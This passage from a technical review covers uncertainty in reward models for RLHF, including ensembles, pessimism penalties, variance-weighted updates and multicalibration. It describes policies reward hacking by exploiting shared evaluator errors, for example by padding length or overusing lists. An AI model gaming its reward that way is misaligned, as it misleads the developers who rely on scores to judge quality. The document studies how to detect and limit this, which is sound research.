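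*RewardUQ* found diminishing returns from larger networks. Their confident-true rate rose faster than their confident-false rate fell, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, calibration error stayed below 0.1 and bound error below 0.01. The clearest exception was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter network, whose bound error rose sharply.

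The ranking score favours accuracy, which may partly explain why the starting network mattered so much. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident on 40 of the correct ones and five of the wrong ones. Its uncertainty is informative, and its ranking score is 0.34. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and its score would rise to 0.40. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by rejecting poorly calibrated settings during tuning, but a model can be well calibrated overall even if its uncertainty estimates don't identify its weak predictions.

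*RewardUQ* trained no policies against these reward models, so its results don't show whether the intervals would still hold once a policy started producing responses unlike those in RewardBench.

### Members that share a mistake

Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that shared one pretrained network with ensembles whose members came from five separate pretraining runs. They used these ensembles, and single reward models, for best-of-N selection of summaries, then checked how often a larger reward model rated the selected summary above one from the starting policy. It did so 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining, and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining.

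All five members of the ensemble shared some errors even though they were pretrained separately. In training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Policies trained to summarise posts wrote summaries twice as long and copied about twice as much from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency instead wrote short summaries with few numbers. The policies trained against individual members mostly drifted in the same directions.

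Ensembles of reward models tend to disagree on close calls and can underestimate uncertainty far from their training data. In the summarisation data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. Every model in an ensemble can learn from this that longer is better and apply the rule to lengths it never saw in training. The models would then agree, and the developer would get no warning. As a policy drifts, the models can therefore disagree more overall while the policy exploits an error they share.

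*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the spread of an ensemble's predictions with the spread of repeated human ratings, and assumes that the two together limit how wrong the reward can be. This assumption fails when a mistake is shared, because a shared mistake does not increase the spread.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can reveal. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c that all of them share and an error u of its own, all independent. Then

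error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

Disagreement depends only on the judges' own errors. The table applies the formulas to four judges whose individual errors always have a total variance of 1.

| Shared variance | Own variance | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
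| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The panel whose judges disagree least is the least accurate. No statistic computed from the scores alone can fix this, because if all the judges add two points to long answers, their scores match those error-free judges would give if long answers really were two points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence of quality.

In tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging scores still helped on grade-school maths problems, where a small language model made 32 attempts at each problem. Selecting an attempt by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using single reward models. The average also overstated the quality of the selected answers less. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct,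 so these results may not carry over to stronger language models.

The error that all the judges share is hard to measure because any noise in the outside measure of quality looks exactly like it. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve the problem in theory. Afrin and Shihab tried using two reward models from different families, neither of them in the panel, as the outside measures. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key to show which model is right.

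## Does discounting uncertain scores protect the policy?

Pessimism, or lowering a score according to how uncertain it is, often reduces the damage from an evaluator's errors. It protects the policy only if the uncertain scores tend to be too high, and its success also depends on how a developer applies the discount. Subtracting a penalty pushes the policy away from all uncertain responses, including good ones, whereas dividing by the variance makes the policy respond less to uncertain scores, whether high or low.

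### Mean, minimum and penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of an ensemble of reward models into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum of the scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty

Averaging an ensemble's scores is not pessimistic, because one member that badly overrates a response can raise the average. Taking the minimum score prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response.

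Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the ensemble's lower scores but pays for each shift. If p gives every member equal weight and Q is the adversary's choice of weights, the pessimistic score is

lowest possible value of [average score under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)] = −β · log(average of exp(−s/β))

With a very large β, shifting weight costs too much and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

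pessimistic score = μ − σ²/2β

This is the penalty rule with λ = 1/(2β). The table applies the rules to two responses scored by five reward models. The scores are invented, with a variance of 0.5 for one response and 11.5 for the other.

| Rule | Response A (5, 6, 6, 6, 7) | Response B (9, 9, 8, 8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Full formula, β = 5 | 5.96 | 5.85 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 5.95 | 5.85 |
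| Full formula, β = 1 | 5.80 | 2.61 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 5.75 | 1.25 |
| Full formula, β = 0.5 | 5.63 | 1.80 |
| Mean − 1 × variance | 5.50 | −4.50 |
| Minimum | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Only the mean ranks B first. The penalty rule closely matches the full formula at β = 5 but not at β = 0.5, where it scores B well below the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the penalty rule for small ensembles, because they have too few scores to estimate the shape of the distribution beyond its variance.

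In training with a KL penalty of strength β, a noisy region gains a bonus of σ²/2β, so subtracting σ²/2β cancels the bonus exactly if σ is correct. Hahami and colleagues also show that a Bayesian calculation without an adversary adds σ²/2β. The minus sign therefore comes from the decision to guard against the worst case, not from uncertainty alone.

They note that the adversary's β need not equal the strength of the KL penalty. In practice, the two can differ greatly. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL penalty of 0.01 and λ = 0.5, whereas the formula would set λ to 50 if β were also 0.01. At that β, the full formula gives the two responses scores of 5.02 and 1.02, practically the minimum for each.

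### How much pessimism adds to averaging

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its preferences, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against each ensemble, using either PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates.

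With 44-million-parameter reward models, best-of-N against an ensemble reached a true reward about 30% higher than against a single model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimization, but using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty did not. In PPO, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty reduced over-optimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of true reward. A policy trained against a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced its true reward.

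Much of this improvement comes from averaging. The next table shows how often policies optimized against an ensemble beat those optimized against its individual members when the labels are noisy.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-N: mean | Best-of-N: penalty | PPO: mean | PPO: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

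Compared with using the ensemble's mean score alone, the penalty raises the win rate by at most four points in best-of-N, but by seven or eight in PPO. These differences are imprecise because win rates in PPO vary by three or four points depending on which individual model an ensemble is compared with. Still, the penalty clearly changed what the policy learned. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a penalty of λ = 0.1.

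Later researchers have used the minimum in other training methods. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each policy in an ensemble implies a reward for every response, and the method uses the lowest of these rewards.

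### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues try to minimise risk, which they define as the chance that training leaves the policy no better than the reference policy in true reward. In their first example, a policy chooses among three responses, and the worst one has by far the noisiest score. Across 1,000 simulated sets of scores, training that ignored the noise left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time. Taking the variances into account reduced this to 0.15%.

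Their method replaces each score with

S(x, y) = [s(x, y) − c(x)] / σ²(x, y)

where c(x) is the average score for the prompt, with each score weighted by 1/σ². A response becomes more likely if it scores above this average and less likely if it scores below, but a noisy score has less effect either way.

The theorem behind the method assumes normally distributed errors with a known covariance, and steps so small that no response's probability could reach zero. It considers all methods that maximise the score within a limited distance of the reference policy, where the distance is a weighted sum of squared changes in probability. The method that uses the error covariance as the weights has the lowest risk. If the errors are independent, it changes the probabilities in proportion to S. The risk of any method in this class is

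risk = Φ( −Σ v(y) · r(y) / √(Σ v(y)² · σ²(y)) )

Here v(y) is the change the method would make to the probability of response y if it knew the true rewards, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The numerator is the true gain from that change, and the denominator is the uncertainty that the errors add. Doubling the change doubles both, so its size does not affect the risk.

The table gives the risk from the formula in two cases, each with four equally likely answers. In the first, the true rewards are 6, 7, 8 and 6, as in the earlier GRPO example, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the first three answers and 4 for the last. In the second, the noisy answer is the best one, with a true reward of 8, and the others have true rewards of 6, 7 and 6.

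| What the policy is trained on | Risk if the noisy answer is one of the worst | Risk if the noisy answer is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 21% | 30% |
| Score − 0.1 × variance | 12% | 43% |
| Score − 0.5 × variance | 0.6% | 90% |
| Scores divided by variance (S) | 8% | 18% |

Subtracting a large penalty for uncertainty assumes that an answer with a noisy score is bad. This works better than any other method if the assumption is right, but almost guarantees harm if it is wrong. Dividing by the variance reduces the risk in both cases.

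Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the variance of a score was unrelated to the response's quality. With 100 responses, the risk was 19% for raw scores, 20% with λ = 0.1, 33% with λ = 1 and 7% with division. Division had no advantage when all the variances were equal, and it needs reasonable estimates of them. In one set of simulations, the risk was 3.4% for raw scores. Division lowered it to 2.3% when the variances were estimated from five ensemble members, but raised it to 5.2% when they were estimated from three.

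These simulations are a hard test for penalties because the steps are small. With small steps, positive and negative errors nearly cancel, so a penalty has little variance bonus to remove.

The theorem does not cover language model training, because it requires steps smaller than the lowest probability of any response, and a long response may have a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues with steps larger than the theorem allows, division usually remained safer than raw scores, but at the largest setting it was riskier in one of 20 cases.

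### Risk in language model training

To test the method on language models, Banerjee and colleagues trained 20 small scoring heads on one shared 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 network. Each PPO run used one head as the reward and estimated the variance from the other 19. They measured the true reward with the same 7-billion-parameter model that Coste and colleagues used. The table shows the share of policies that ended up no better than the reference policy, for each limit on their KL divergence from it.

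| Policy and training reward | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, raw score | 15.5% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, score − 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, divided by variance | 14.8% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw score | 27.7% | 36.3% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, score − 0.1 × variance | 26.7% | 33.8% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
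| Qwen2.5-7B, divided by variance | 7.0% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

Division made a very large difference for Qwen and a moderate one for Pythia when the policy could move far. Each figure comes from at most 76 policies, so small differences mean little. The rewards were also unusually poor, since heads ranked only 58.6% of held-out pairs correctly on average.

Repeating the Qwen experiment with five heads instead of 20 raised the risk under division to between 14% and 22%. But the risk with raw scores, which don't use the variance, also rose, to between 48% and 74%, so something besides the quality of the variance estimate must have differed between the experiments.

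In a separate test, Banerjee and colleagues kept the steps small enough for the theorem to apply. They generated 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and calculated the best small step exactly. With all 16 responses equally likely at the start, division lowered the risk only from 29% to 24%. They found that the variances of real responses differed less than those in their simulations, which limits how much division can help.

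### Why the penalty worked in one study and not the other

Coste and colleagues found that subtracting the variance helped, but in the PPO runs by Banerjee and colleagues, it did no better than using raw scores. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the different results.

Coste and colleagues subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the mean score of five reward models and compared the result with single models, so their improvement includes the benefit of averaging. Banerjee and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the score of one of their 20 heads. They didn't train a policy on the average of all 20, which is the obvious alternative for a developer who has already trained the heads.

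The penalties also differed in strength. Banerjee and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which they describe as the best setting in the earlier study, but Coste and colleagues report that 0.5 worked best in best-of-N. The same λ can also be strong for one ensemble and weak for another, because doubling all the scores doubles their mean but quadruples their variance. Heads that share a network may give such similar scores that a tenth of their variance is negligible, which would explain why raw and penalised scores gave nearly identical results. Division didn't have this problem because Banerjee and colleagues rescaled the divided scores to the same overall size as the raw ones, so only the relative variances mattered.

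Finally, Coste and colleagues measured average true reward and win rates, while Banerjee and colleagues measured risk. Many developers would prefer a method that improves the policy greatly in nine runs out of ten and harms it slightly in the tenth to one that improves it slightly in every run, but the first has a risk of 10% and the second a risk of zero.

The negative result therefore shows that a small penalty on a single reward model achieves little, but a larger penalty on an ensemble's mean might still work.

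An earlier study, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), reported both risk and average reward. It multiplied the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its score, and trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the risk fell from 29% to 5%, while the average true reward was statistically the same (0.31 with PPO and 0.34 with the new method). In the other six settings, which used automated judges, the risk fell by 5 to 29 percentage points.

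Some of this improvement may simply come from a stronger KL penalty. Multiplying the penalty by the variance strengthens it wherever the variance is above 1, so the policies may have varied less because they moved less. The settings with judges were also idealised. The judge gave a range for each response, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. The errors therefore averaged zero, and their variance was known exactly.

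The 2025 study also gives a formula for the optimal policy, in which a response's weight depends on its score divided by the score's variance. The formula leaves out a constant that should be subtracted from every score for the same prompt before dividing. Without it, adding five points to all the scores would change the policy, even though a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The 2026 method includes this constant as c(x).

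### Reweighting advantages in GRPO

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose UARM, a method for GRPO. Their reward model predicts many quantiles of the rating a response would get, which divide the range of ratings into bands of equal probability. For each response, UARM takes the narrowest interval made up of a fixed number of neighbouring bands. It chooses that number with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to guarantee how often the intervals contain the actual rating. UARM picks the smallest number of bands whose intervals contain about 90% of the ratings in a calibration set. Responses with more uncertain ratings get wider intervals.

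During training, UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance Nᵢ². It estimates the variance of true quality in the group, S², by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the scores. The new advantage is

Aᵢ = [S² / (S² + Nᵢ²)] · (sᵢ − average score in the group) / S

The fraction in brackets is the same shrinkage factor that corrects best-of-N selection under uneven noise. The next table applies each method to the group of four answers from the GRPO example, in which an answer worth 6 scored 15. It assumes that the standard deviations of the errors are known.

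| True reward | Score | Standard deviation of errors | Ordinary GRPO | Score − 0.1 × variance | Score − 0.5 × variance | Divided by variance | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.90 | −1.52 | −1.53 | −0.95 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | −0.57 | −0.56 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.64 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | −0.28 | −0.22 | +1.18 | +1.10 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 4 | +1.70 | +1.68 | +0.51 | +0.64 | +0.70 |

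UARM more than halves the advantage of the misjudged answer, but that answer is still the only one it encourages. UARM subtracts the ordinary group average, which the misjudged score has raised to 9, so the best answer still counts as below average. The same happens in an example by Pan and colleagues, where a good response scores 8, a padded one scores 20 and the group average is 9. UARM can shrink the padded response's advantage toward zero, but it can't make the good response's advantage positive. Dividing by the variance works better here because it uses a weighted average, to which the noisy score contributes little.

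Pan and colleagues tested how well the intervals identify reliable scores. On three datasets of rated responses, they measured how much of the variation in ratings the reward model explained in the half of the test set with the narrowest intervals.

| Dataset | Random half | Best rival method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 96% | 99% |

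The intervals identify reliable scores much better than chance and slightly better than the best competing method. Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only how well it predicts ratings. They leave a broader evaluation of policy training to future work.

The 90% guarantee holds only if new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Training moves the policy away from that distribution, so the intervals for its responses may then be too narrow. Even without this shift, the guarantee is an average over all responses. Intervals could meet it by containing 95% of the ratings for nine tenths of responses and only 45% for the rest. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response as the calibration set grows, but this requires the predicted quantiles to be close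 to the true ones, which is least likely for unfamiliar responses.

### What pessimism costs

The main objection to pessimism is that a response's score may be uncertain because the response is original, not because it is bad. If a reward model was trained on few answers in verse, its score for a good poem will be uncertain, and a penalty will lower that score. The policy will then write fewer poems, so a developer who collects labels on the policy's output will have even fewer chances to discover that people like poems.

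Whether a penalty for uncertainty helps depends on whether the uncertain scores are too high on average. If the ensemble's mean were the best estimate of a response's quality given all the evidence, subtracting anything from it would make the expected outcome worse. But raw scores are not shrunk to account for their uncertainty, and strong optimization selects responses whose scores have large positive errors. A penalty is therefore easier to justify when choosing among 12,500 candidates than among four.

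Taking the minimum score has the largest drawbacks of the ensemble rules. Coste and colleagues note that it can reduce performance because it is so conservative, and Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that it can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors. A single member that consistently scores poems too low would be enough to discourage the policy from writing them.

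Dividing by the variance is gentler because it mostly leaves an uncertain response at its original probability, but the policy still learns little about that response. If scores for poems are uncertain and the reference policy rarely writes poems, the trained policy will rarely write them either.

UARM has a different drawback because its intervals reflect how much people's ratings vary as well as the reward model's uncertainty. It therefore discounts an answer that some people love and others hate, even if the reward model estimates the average rating precisely. More data would not remove this discount.

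Users in regions with little training data can also lose out, in ways that differ between the methods. In the earlier example, scores are noisier for Swahili questions than for English ones. A penalty wouldn't change the choice between answers to the same question in that example, but it would exclude Swahili answers from a training set selected by comparing answers across questions.

Dividing each score by its error variance shrinks the updates from Swahili questions. With the variances used earlier (1 for true quality, 0.25 for errors in English and 4 for errors in Swahili), a typical divided score is eight times as large in English as in Swahili, so the policy would improve mainly for English speakers. Ignoring the Swahili scores' unreliability would not help Swahili speakers much either, but a method meant to protect the whole policy can leave them with almost none of the benefit.

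UARM can remove nearly all of the Swahili training signal. It divides the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645, which gives twice the standard deviation when errors are normally distributed, so it overestimates the noise variance by a factor of four. For Swahili, it would estimate a noise variance of 16, while the total variance of the scores is only 5. Its estimate of S² would then drop to almost zero, and so would every advantage. With the correct noise variance, the Swahili advantages would typically be half as large as the English ones.

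Discounting uncertain scores is different from keeping a policy close to its reference, which one study suggests can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found more reward hacking in later training when a policy's initial training had been more conservative. The evidence is weak because the study covers only three settings, and the loss of variety that is supposed to explain the effect was barely measurable.

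A penalty based on disagreement can also steer the policy toward responses with less reliable scores, because it misses errors that all the evaluators share. In the earlier example based on formulas by Afrin and Shihab, the panel of four judges disagrees least when its average score is least accurate. If 10% of the error variance is shared on one kind of response and 90% on another, a penalty with λ = 0.5 averages 0.34 points for the first kind and 0.04 for the second, even though the second kind's average score is less reliable.

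## What do multiaccuracy and multicalibration guarantee?

Multiaccuracy guarantees that an evaluator's errors average close to zero in each of a chosen set of groups. Multicalibration guarantees the same at every score level within each group, so if the groups separate long answers from short ones, a score of 0.8 means the same for both. Multicalibration removes the advantage that noisy scores have in selection, but it doesn't help the evaluator tell good responses from bad ones. It protects a policy in training only if the groups capture how the policy's responses change.

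### Average errors and errors at each score

Both conditions come from research on fair predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed that predictions should be right for every subgroup that a simple computation can pick out, not only for a few protected groups. For an evaluator, the groups consist of prompt-response pairs (x, y) instead of people. The evaluator's score s(x, y), between 0 and 1, predicts the true reward r(x, y), such as the chance that a person approves of the response.

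Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, use a collection of test functions c(x, y) with values from −1 to 1. The score is multiaccurate if every test function satisfies

| average of c(x, y) · [s(x, y) − r(x, y)] | ≤ α

The simplest test function equals 1 for pairs in a group and 0 for all other pairs. The tolerance α then bounds the group's error averaged over the whole dataset, so the bound is loose for small groups. If α is 0.01 and a group makes up 5% of the data, the average error inside the group can be as large as 0.2.

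Multicalibration also separates the pairs by score. For every group S in the collection and every score v, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require

| average of [s(x, y) − r(x, y)] over pairs in S with score v | ≤ α

The groups may overlap, and the tolerance applies within each group. Up to a share α of each group may break the rule, which matters later for selection.

Suppose every response in a group deserves 0.5, but the evaluator gives half of them 1 and the other half 0. The average score is right, so the evaluator is multiaccurate for this group. It is not calibrated, because the responses that scored 1 deserve 0.5. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this case to show why average accuracy is too weak. It is an extreme case of noise without bias. A selector would choose the responses that scored 1, although they are no better than the rest.

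Calibration within one group can also hide errors. If half of the responses in a group deserve a score of 1 and the other half deserve 0, giving every response 0.5 is calibrated for the group as a whole. This scoring fails multicalibration only if the better half is one of the chosen groups.

### The correction algorithm

The standard way to achieve multicalibration starts from an existing score and a set of labeled examples:

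1. Divide the examples into cells, one for each combination of a group and a score band.
2. Compare the average score in each cell with the average label.
3. Choose a cell where the two differ by more than α and shift all its scores by the difference.
4. Sort the examples into bands again and repeat until no cell differs by more than α.

The next table uses invented figures to show two rounds of corrections on four equally common types of response. The two groups are long answers and code, and long code belongs to both. The last column shows the result if the corrections shift whole groups, ignoring score bands, until each group has an average error of zero.

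| Type of response | True reward | Starting score | After round 1 | After round 2 | Multiaccuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prose | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Long prose | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Short code | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Long code | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

At the start, scores are too high by an average of 0.20 for long answers and 0.15 for code. Round 1 lowers all long answers by 0.20, which leaves code with scores of either 0.60 or 0.40. The 0.60 scores are correct, but the code at 0.40 should score 0.30, so round 2 lowers it by 0.10. The long answers still at 0.40 are now all prose and should score 0.50, so round 3 raises them by 0.10. Every score is then correct.

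Under multiaccuracy alone, three of the four types still have errors of about 0.07. The errors on long prose and long code cancel, as do those on short and long code.

The algorithm stops because every correction makes the scores more accurate. If a cell contains a share p of the data and has an average error of δ, shifting its scores to remove that error lowers the mean squared error by p · δ². Round 1 lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 and round 2 by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. The mean squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero. The algorithm ignores very small cells, so each correction lowers the error by at least a minimum amount, which limits the number of corrections.

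That argument assumes the cell averages are accurate. Cells with few labels can have misleading averages, and the algorithm then fits noise. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by using larger cells, such as all members of a group whose scores are at least 0.7.

Correction can make a model less accurate on some groups even if overall accuracy improves. Kim and colleagues corrected a model that classified faces as male or female, without giving the correction procedure anyone's gender or race. The error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3% on women but rose from 0.7% to 3.2% on men. Their "do no harm" theorem allows this increase because it only limits a group's new error rate to three times the old one plus an amount that depends on the tolerance.

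Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove how many labels are enough. Leaving out constants and minor factors, and writing γ for the smallest group's share of the data, the numbers are

multiaccuracy: log(number of groups) / (α² · γ)

multicalibration: log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

Adding groups requires few extra labels, but increasing precision requires many. Halving α takes four times as many labels for multiaccuracy and about 45 times as many for multicalibration. These are worst-case guarantees, so a developer may need fewer labels in practice. Even so, estimating the approval rate in a single cell to within five percentage points can take about 385 labels. If the group makes up 5% of the data and the score band contains a tenth of the group, a developer would have to label about 77,000 randomly sampled examples to get 385 from that cell.

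### What happens to a noisy region

In the earlier best-of-N example, the errors averaged zero in both regions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in region A and 2 in region B. Because the averages are zero, the evaluator already satisfies multiaccuracy on the two regions. It is not multicalibrated, though, because responses with a score of 3 have an average quality of 2.4 in A and only 0.6 in B. Multicalibration would require lowering their scores to those averages.

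Multicalibration therefore applies the shrinkage that corrects best-of-N selection under uneven noise. The developer doesn't need to know the spread of the errors or assume that they are normally distributed, because the labels show the average quality at each score.

Detommaso and colleagues use a standard formula that shows how much calibration can achieve:

mean squared error = calibration error + variance of the true reward among responses with the same score

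Calibration removes only the calibration error term, which here is the average squared difference between a score and the average true reward of responses with that score.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error of the raw scores | 0.25 | 4 |
| Part that calibration removes | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| Part that remains | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Calibration removes most of the error in B, but the remaining error is four times as large as in A. It doesn't change the order of the responses within B, so best-of-eight selection still gives an expected quality of 0.64. An evaluator that couldn't distinguish better responses from worse ones in a region could be perfectly calibrated there by giving every response the region's average quality as its score.

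Calibrating the two regions together would give every response with a raw score of 3 a calibrated score of 0.81, which is far too low for A and too high for B. The average error in each region would still be zero, so the pooled score meets an intermediate condition that *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) calls calibrated multiaccuracy. This condition combines overall calibration with multiaccuracy and is easier to achieve than multicalibration. However, if the tests use only region membership, it leaves noisy responses with undeserved high scores. A test function that multiplies the score by membership in B would detect this error.

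Errors can still cancel out within any group that the developer has not divided further. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a model that predicts whether a language model's answers are correct. They first calibrated it by topic. Among computer-security answers given a 70–80% chance of being correct, the average prediction was 76% and 75% were correct. But only 50% of these answers were correct when the language model's reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proves that a correction based on embeddings can also limit bias in groups that nobody listed, if the embeddings capture enough about the group or about the judge's errors in it.

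No correction can make up for missing information about quality. In a simplified model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain from M human comparisons, however the developer turns them into scores:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the KL divergence allowed from the reference policy, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large, increasing pM from 1,000 to 1 million raises the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The model makes the pessimistic assumption that the quality of one response reveals nothing about the quality of others, but a curve of the same form closely fitted the paper's experiments with real reward models.

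### Errors under a new policy

Developers usually calibrate an evaluator on responses from the reference policy π₀, but optimization produces a different policy π. The gap between the proxy score and the true reward under π is

average of (s − r) under π = average of [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] · (s − r) under π₀

If a type of response makes up 1% of the reference policy's output and 50% of the new policy's, its errors count 50 times as much as before. The equation implies that the gap is small if the ratio π/π₀, suitably scaled, is one of the test functions in a multiaccuracy guarantee.

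*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) proves this result for predictions about populations. A predictor trained on one population can estimate the average outcome in another to within the tolerance if the test functions include the ratio between the two populations. If the closest test function only approximates the ratio, the guarantee weakens by the size of the mismatch.

In one experiment, a corrected predictor trained on one US health survey estimated 15-year mortality in a second survey to within 0.5 percentage points. The uncorrected predictor was already within 1.1 points, while using the first survey's average would have given an error of 10.1 points. In another experiment, with artificial differences between populations, a correction based on decision trees left considerable errors when the difference followed a logistic formula. The test functions therefore have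 to suit the change in population.

The theorem assumes that the same person would have the same chance of each outcome in both populations. For policies, this means that the quality of a response to a given prompt can't depend on which policy produced it. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it would fail if users' tastes changed. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that the test functions must then depend on the outcomes as well as the inputs. Responses that the reference policy never produces are another problem, because samples from it can't be used to measure the error in their scores.

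### Best-of-N and the KL-penalised optimum

Developers rarely know in advance how training will change a policy's probabilities, but the earlier formulas give the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one in two idealised cases. The ratio is N · u^(N−1) for best-of-N without ties, where u is the response's quantile, and exp(s(x, y) / β) / Z(x) for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Both ratios depend only on the prompt and the score, so all responses to one prompt with the same score get the same weight, and their contribution to the gap is proportional to their average error. If the evaluator is calibrated within each prompt, that average error is zero at every score, so the gap is zero for any N or β.

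This argument is a short derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem about reward models. A closely related lemma in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) shows that any decision rule based only on a calibrated prediction has the same average loss on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from the prediction.

Perfect calibration within each prompt also rules out over-optimization in these two cases. The chosen response's average true reward equals its average score, which never falls as N grows or β shrinks. In the earlier example where half the responses were correct and the incorrect ones had more widely spread scores, best-of-N accuracy fell from 73% with four candidates to 9% with 1,024. A calibrated evaluator would prevent this drop by replacing each raw score with the probability that the response is correct.

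| Raw score | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 21% | 77% | 80% | 67% | 6% |

Selecting by the calibrated score favours responses with raw scores near 1.33, and accuracy rises toward 80% as N grows. It can't go higher because no raw score is stronger evidence that a response is correct than a score near 1.33.

Calibration over all prompts together gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose there are two questions with two equally likely responses each.

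| Question | Response | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | b | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | c | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | d | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two responses that score 0.6 have an average true reward of 0.6, so the evaluator is perfectly calibrated over the four responses. Picking the top-scoring response to each question raises the average score from 0.6 to 0.7, but the average true reward stays at 0.6. The scores reflect which question gets better answers, but not which answer to a question is better.

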